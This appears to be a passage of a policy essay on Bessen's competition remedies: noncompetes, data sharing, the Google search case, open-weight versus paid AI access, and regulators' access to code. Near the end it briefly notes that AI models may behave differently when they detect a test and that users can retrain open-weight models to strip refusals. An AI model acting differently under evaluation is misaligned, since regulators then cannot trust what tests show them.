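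Courts can also block a move to a rival when the employee never signed a noncompete. Some states accept the doctrine of inevitable disclosure as part of trade secret law, which lets a court keep someone out of a new job they could not do without using their former employer's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager from starting work at Quaker Oats for several months. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete, and PepsiCo did not have to show that he had taken anything.

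California courts reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also bars judges from preventing someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows, but employers can still sue under state law. If a ban on noncompetes did not also address inevitable disclosure, employers in some states could still keep workers from joining rivals.

Bessen wants federal restrictions on noncompetes because he thinks the evidence shows that they reduce job changes, new businesses and patenting. He also wants simpler immigration rules for skilled workers, since startups often lack the staff that large employers have to handle the current ones. He cites Roach and Skrentny's finding that foreign students earning doctorates in science and engineering at American universities were as likely as American students to receive job offers from startups, but 56 percent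 less likely to work at one. Some foreign graduates may prefer secure jobs, but those whose right to stay in the country depends on an employer have good reason to.

### What stricter noncompetes do to invention

*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023) is the most thorough study. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei scored how easily employers could enforce noncompetes in every state and the District of Columbia for each year from 1991 to 2014. Most changes in enforceability came from precedent-setting court decisions. They compared patenting in states where the law changed with states where it did not, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited more often.

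An average-sized increase in enforceability reduced patenting by 16 to 18 percent. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. Reinmuth and Rockall used a different source to track changes in state law and found a similar fall of 13 percent.

Johnson and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that patenting fell simply because noncompetes made it safer for companies to keep inventions secret. Patenting also fell in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because competitors can easily work out how a product is made. And companies did not report having more valuable trade secrets.

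When noncompetes became easier to enforce, publicly traded firms spent more on research and development, as defenders of noncompetes would predict, but they obtained fewer patents. The researchers attribute this to inventors changing jobs less, so that ideas spread less. In support, they found that patenting fell most in the technologies where job changes fell most, and that the effect was twice as large for patents that built on other American companies' work as for patents that did not.

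This is better evidence on the trade-off between access and investment than the historical studies of compulsory licensing, because companies knew the law before they decided what to spend, and researchers could observe how both spending and results changed. Protecting companies' investment led them to spend more on research but invent less.

Johnson and colleagues also test whether looser rules merely draw inventors from one state to another, which would make a national policy pointless. Patenting fell nationwide in technologies concentrated in states that tightened their rules. The researchers estimate that if every state tightened its rules by the average amount, patenting in a typical technology would fall by 23 percent, compared with 18 percent within a single state that tightened alone.

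### The case for keeping noncompetes

In *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), the legal scholars Barnett and Sichelman argue that earlier research did not justify banning noncompetes. Critics of these agreements often say that Silicon Valley overtook the technology industry around Boston because California does not enforce them and Massachusetts did. Barnett and Sichelman reply that this legal difference cannot adequately explain what happened, and that the best-known statistical studies do not establish that noncompetes reduce innovation. They would have courts continue to judge whether each agreement is reasonable.

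They were right to be skeptical of a comparison between two regions that differed in many other ways. Johnson and colleagues wrote partly in response to such criticism, and they answer much of it by using every change in state law over 24 years rather than depending on Silicon Valley. Their study still has limits, because judges may have changed the law for reasons connected to the local economy, and a complete ban would be a much larger step than a typical court ruling.

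The argument about training has more support. An employer has less reason to teach valuable skills if the employee can immediately take them to a competitor. Starr (2019), in *Consider This*, found that moving from no enforcement of noncompetes to average enforcement was associated with 14 percent more training and 4 percent lower hourly wages. Bessen accepts that noncompetes may encourage training but still thinks restricting them would do more good than harm. The patent evidence supports that judgment for inventors. It is less informative about other workers, including the logistics and data specialists who run systems like Walmart's, because companies rarely patent what those people know.

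Letting employees move freely might also help dominant firms, which Bessen says are winning the "talent war" by paying more. A small company's noncompetes may be the only thing that stops a larger one from hiring its best engineers. But Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes led to fewer new businesses and an especially sharp drop in patenting by startups. Small firms seem to lose more from the hires that noncompetes prevent than they gain from the employees that noncompetes help them keep.

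### The failed federal ban

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a rule that would have banned nearly all noncompetes. This was close to what Bessen had asked for three years earlier. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency had exceeded its authority. The FTC appealed, but under new leadership it dropped the appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge noncompetes case by case.

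Noncompetes therefore remain mainly a matter of state law. California has long refused to enforce them against ordinary employees, and Minnesota banned new ones in 2023. Other states, including Illinois and Colorado, ban them only for workers who earn less than a set amount. In 2025, Florida instead allowed employers to enforce noncompetes of up to four years against highly paid employees.

Pay limits make sense to protect workers with little bargaining power, such as cooks and security guards. They do much less to spread technology, because the engineers and managers who understand a leading firm's systems usually earn too much to qualify. A law meant to spread technology would have to cover those people, whom employers have the most reason to keep.

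Both of Bessen's remedies ran into the same legal problem. The CFPB and the FTC each wrote a broad rule under an existing statute, and in each case a judge found that the agency had exceeded, or probably exceeded, what Congress allowed. New legislation would be a more secure basis for either remedy, though Bessen had hoped existing law would be enough for bank data.

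## What the proposals imply for AI and data-driven platforms

Several years before ChatGPT, Bessen (2018) warned in *The Policy Challenge of Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning "may well exacerbate" the dominance of large firms, because a company needs both skilled employees and large datasets to use it. In the working paper's abstract, Bessen wrote more firmly that AI "will exacerbate a damaging trend."

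He has said much less about generative AI, the kind that writes text and computer code. *The New Goliaths* came out a few months before ChatGPT, and SCL's *Book Review* (2023) found few concrete predictions in it about competition in AI. Bessen's list of works from February 2026 has no title on generative AI and market power. A talk he gave about AI in January 2025 was about jobs, according to ILO's *What will AI do to our work?*. Others therefore mostly have to infer what his remedies imply for today's AI companies.

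Bessen said on Capitalisn't that a system can run on open-source code and still be proprietary, and he gave AI software as an example. Opening an AI company's code might therefore do little for rivals that lack its data or its organization.

### How Nuance lost to its own customers

Bessen's main example from AI is Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company formed by a merger in 2005. Earlier systems recognized only limited vocabularies, but by the late 2000s Nuance's software could transcribe speech on any subject in real time. Apple based its assistant Siri on the software, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft wanted it too. Nuance's sales grew by an average of 27 percent a year for almost a decade, reached $1.7 billion in 2013, and then stopped growing.

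Nuance's customers had begun to build their own systems. Bessen reports that Amazon assigned more than 10,000 engineers to its Alexa products, over ten times Nuance's core research staff at its peak, and that the large technology companies hired away Nuance's top people. He thinks these companies' data, products and customers mattered even more than their money, because hundreds of millions of devices and billions of daily searches let them keep improving. Nuance retreated to niches such as health care, and Microsoft bought it in 2021.

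This supports Bessen's claim that innovative firms can enter a market but struggle to grow, though it fits his remedies less well. Nuance was the technological leader, and it licensed its technology widely, as he wants leaders to do. Its licensees were much larger companies, which then replaced it. Nuance's employees were also free enough to leave, and they took their knowledge to these companies. Of Bessen's remedies, only access to the large companies' data would clearly have helped Nuance.

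Even that data advantage did not last. OpenAI trained a speech-recognition model, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and released it in September 2022 for anyone to download. Public recordings had become a good enough substitute for private ones, at least for a developer that could afford the computing power.

### What AI startups say they need

For *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,517 AI startups and received answers from 325. Just over half trained their products on their own proprietary data. These startups later raised more venture capital than similar ones without such data, especially in markets where data gives a greater advantage. However, the researchers had funding records for only 159 of the firms, and a promising startup may find it easier both to collect data and to attract investors.

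According to *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024), language models have made data more important to startups. Building a language model from scratch is very expensive, so startups usually adapt an existing one, which requires data suited to the task. In the survey's earlier rounds, 83 percent of respondents used their customers' data to train their models. About half of the startups that used customer data kept the right to reuse it.

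These contracts are encouraging, because a hospital or manufacturer with plenty of data and few AI specialists has its own reasons to share its data. A startup that wants to compete with the data's owner is in a much worse position, and Bessen's remedies would matter there.

Later evidence also suggests that startups have more trouble growing than entering the market. Impink (2026), in *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling*, concludes that the cost of building production systems no longer keeps AI startups out, but that resources controlled by established companies shape how startups grow and whether they are acquired. Impink bases this on a survey of 669 startups, which depend heavily on established companies' data processes and infrastructure.

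### Opening Google without breaking it up

The best recent test of Bessen's preference for opening technology over breaking companies up is the American government's case against Google over its search engine. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser, stop the payments and share search data with rivals. It also wanted the option of forcing Google to sell Android, its phone operating system, if other measures failed.

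In September 2025 Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android. He reasoned that Google had not used either to impose the illegal restraints, and that selling Chrome would be messy and risky. He ordered Google to give qualified competitors part of its search index and some of its data on how people use search results, but not its advertising data. Google must also supply these competitors with search results while they build their own engines. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including for Google's AI app, Gemini, but let Google keep paying for default placement.

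Sharing a large search engine's click data with its rivals is close to what Bessen recommends, since the company stays whole and the rivals get data they could not collect themselves. Clicks indicate which results people found useful, and a small search engine gets too few of them.

A better search engine still has to reach users, and Google can outbid a smaller rival for the default position on a phone. Bell's free patents had no measurable effect on telephone equipment while its local companies bought only from Western Electric. Mehta's order may likewise leave rivals struggling to reach customers, although phone users can change search engines in a minute, a choice Bell's customers did not have.

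The order also came slowly. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to delay the data sharing, and the government appealed in February, more than five years after it had sued. By then many people had begun asking chatbots the questions they used to type into Google.

On Capitalisn't, Zingales had suggested a simpler rule that would make Google and Facebook share their data publicly after six months, when the companies say the data are useless. Bessen thought this might make sense for social media but said each industry would need its own rules. Even a single "like" on Facebook is tied to information about the user's friends. Mehta's experience supports Bessen's caution. For search alone, he had to decide which data to share and with whom, and he set up a committee of technical experts to help carry out the order.

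### Renting a model and downloading one

An AI company can open its model in two main ways. It can keep the model on its own computers and charge customers for each use, or it can release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

Bessen has not compared these options, but paid access looks a lot like Amazon's cloud. A startup gets an expensive technology without building it, while the owner sets the price and can cut the startup off. Paid access also raises Zingales's worry about customers who come to depend on a platform, particularly when the AI company sells products that compete with theirs.

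Open-weight release gives up more control, because the owner cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. It also limits what other AI companies can charge, since their customers can switch to a free model if it is good enough for the job.

AI models called "open" differ in how much outsiders can do with them. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, found that the word often served more as marketing than as a technical description. A company can publish a model's parameters but withhold the training data and code, so others can adapt the model but not rebuild it.

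How much either kind of access helps depends on what is scarce. Bessen's remedies suit software because, as he told Zingales, copying finished code costs almost nothing. But a computer chip training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time, so an order to share chips would take them away from their owner. Governments would have to help increase the supply or decide who gets to use it. Partly for this reason, Aghion goes beyond Bessen's program in *Ignore the doomsayers* and recommends combining competition policy with industrial policy that gives smaller firms better access to data and computing power.

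Publishing research is evidently not enough to spread the know-how needed to use it. In *Is Distance from Innovation a Barrier to the Adoption of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), Hunt, Cockburn and Bessen used job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to track how AI skills spread from places that had led early AI research. The share of advertised jobs requiring those skills grew 17 percent less in places that were 125 miles farther away. State borders explained a fifth of the effect, possibly because they discourage people from moving and taking their knowledge with them.

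A startup that builds on someone else's model is usually short of data and skilled people, and Bessen's remedies could help with both. A company that wants to build its own leading model also needs enormous computing power, and he offers no obvious remedy for that.

### Does AI favor large firms?

Large firms have more data and can spread the fixed cost of adopting AI over more sales, but small firms can rent AI capabilities they could never have built. In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), Firooz, Leduc and Liu find that the balance between these advantages may have changed.

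They measured each industry's use of AI by the share of job advertisements that listed AI skills. From 2010 to 2018, in industries where that share grew one standard deviation faster, the top firm's share of sales rose by about 8 percentage points more. From 2019 to 2025 this relationship almost disappeared, but industries that adopted more AI continued to see larger increases in markups, the gap between prices and costs.

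The paper, which is still an incomplete draft, explains the change with a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI:

1. Large firms adopt first, because they can best afford the fixed cost.
2. As AI gets cheaper, they use more of it and take customers from smaller rivals, so concentration rises.
3. More small firms then find AI worth adopting and win some customers back.
4. Once about 15 percent of firms use AI, the gains of new adopters outweigh those of the early ones, and concentration falls.

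Firooz and colleagues put current American adoption at about 18 percent, so they expect concentration to fall from here.

This supports Bessen's belief that wider diffusion would weaken the leaders, but here AI spreads because it gets cheaper, without any order to share it. The sales data, however, cover only publicly traded companies, so they miss most small firms. The basic model also assumes that firms sell their data in a competitive market, whereas Bessen's complaint is that leading firms keep theirs. This assumption is less of a problem because the predicted rise and fall still occurs when firms in the model can also combine AI with their own data.

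A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as adoption. In 2018 Bessen pointed out that restaurants gain little advantage from payment systems that every competitor can buy. A chatbot subscription may also give a firm little advantage, while a retailer that builds AI into its logistics has a system its rivals cannot buy from a vendor. Subscriptions alone could push the adoption rate past 15 percent.

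Firooz and colleagues also describe research by Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes that complicates Bessen's favorite example, Amazon's cloud. It found that cheaper computing of this kind favored large firms with a lot of data and increased concentration, while better processing of raw data, including the advances behind today's language models, helped smaller firms. Jin and McElheran's finding that renting computers helped young factories is compatible with this, because a service can help small firms survive while helping large ones even more. Opening one part of a system may therefore mainly benefit firms that already own the other parts, such as the data.

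### Separate the layers, wait, or open the chokepoints

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman call for structural separation, which would bar a company that controls one layer of the industry, such as cloud computing, from running a business in another, such as AI models. They doubt that open-source models will provide enough competition by themselves, because the people who build and run them still need chips and cloud services from a few large suppliers.

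Separation would address a problem that open access does not. A cloud provider that also sells AI models has a reason to treat rival developers badly, and regulators may struggle to detect this. But the large cloud companies have paid for much of the industry's growth. Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, as Amazon and Google did in Anthropic. A strict separation rule could have prevented those investments and left fewer independent developers.

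Jonathan Barnett, who also defended noncompetes, sees little need for early intervention in the AI market. Firooz and colleagues' results give some support for waiting, but only in industries that use AI. They do not show that the companies supplying chips, cloud services or leading models will face more competition. Waiting also has drawbacks, as the long case against Google shows.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wants open access at the industry's chokepoints. His position is the closest to Bessen's. Its advantage is that it concentrates on whichever layer rivals need, but the chokepoints change over time. A regulator who had studied speech recognition in 2019 might reasonably have ordered Amazon to share its recordings, and three years later a free model would have made much of that work unnecessary.

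For AI, open access seems a better first step than separation when a company can serve more customers at little cost, as with data or software. The case for separation is stronger when capacity is limited and the owner competes with its customers, because it cannot use the chips it rents to rivals.

### Letting regulators see the code

Bessen makes a separate argument for opening code to regulators. His main example is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that recognized an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test ended. Researchers at West Virginia University tested a Passat on real roads and found that it emitted nitrogen oxides at twenty times the level measured in the official test. Volkswagen had to recall 11 million vehicles.

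Bessen says that regulators could not prove the cheating without seeing the code, and that American copyright law made it illegal to look without the manufacturer's permission. He wants regulators to have access to code and data, more technical staff, and better security for what they receive. He concedes that mandatory sharing might slightly weaken manufacturers' incentive to innovate, but he considers that a far-fetched reason to deny regulators access. His judgment seems right, because regulators do not compete with manufacturers.

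His account of the law is too simple, however. The copyright provision he blames contains an exception for authorized government investigations, so it hindered independent researchers more than regulators. Regulators also did not need the code to get a confession. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesel models for the next year without a proper explanation. The admission was mainly the result of road tests and the power to withhold approval, although access to the code might have exposed the cheating years earlier.

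The European Union has given its regulators similar powers over AI. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The Commission can use its own staff or independent experts and can demand access to a model, including its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the law serves Bessen's aim of effective regulation but does not help competitors.

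Source code would reveal less about an AI model than about a Volkswagen. An engineer could point to the lines of Volkswagen's code that detected an emissions test, but a model's behavior comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can simply read. Regulators therefore have to run the model and watch what it does, and the model may behave differently when it detects a test, even if no one programmed it to. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognized that it was being tested. The Commission will also need evidence from outside tests, such as records of how a model behaves in ordinary use.

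### When wider access helps the wrong people

Bessen acknowledged in 2021 that sharing code and data could create cybersecurity problems, but he was thinking of systems that run stores and banks. A stranger who obtained Walmart's inventory software could do only limited harm, whereas a capable AI model might help someone break into a hospital's computers or, at worst, make a biological weapon.

The best argument against releasing such a model is that nobody can undo the release. Users can retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or repair a flaw in their copies. Paid access gives honest companies most of the benefit and lets the developer watch for abuse and close abusers' accounts.

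On the other side, restricted access lets a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology, and they have a financial interest in that decision. A developer can turn away a competitor and claim it did so for safety, and outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim. Defenders also need good tools. A small software company may want to search its own code for weaknesses without sending it to a larger rival, and independent researchers can study a model more thoroughly when they have its parameters.

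The argument for openness is convincing for most models, because they add little to what a criminal can already find. It is much weaker for a model that would give real help to someone making a weapon, since the harm from a single misuse could outweigh the benefits of a great deal of extra competition. For those models, governments could require paid access on fair terms and let an outside body review any refusal. Mehta's order already takes a similar approach by requiring Google to share its data, but only with competitors that qualify.
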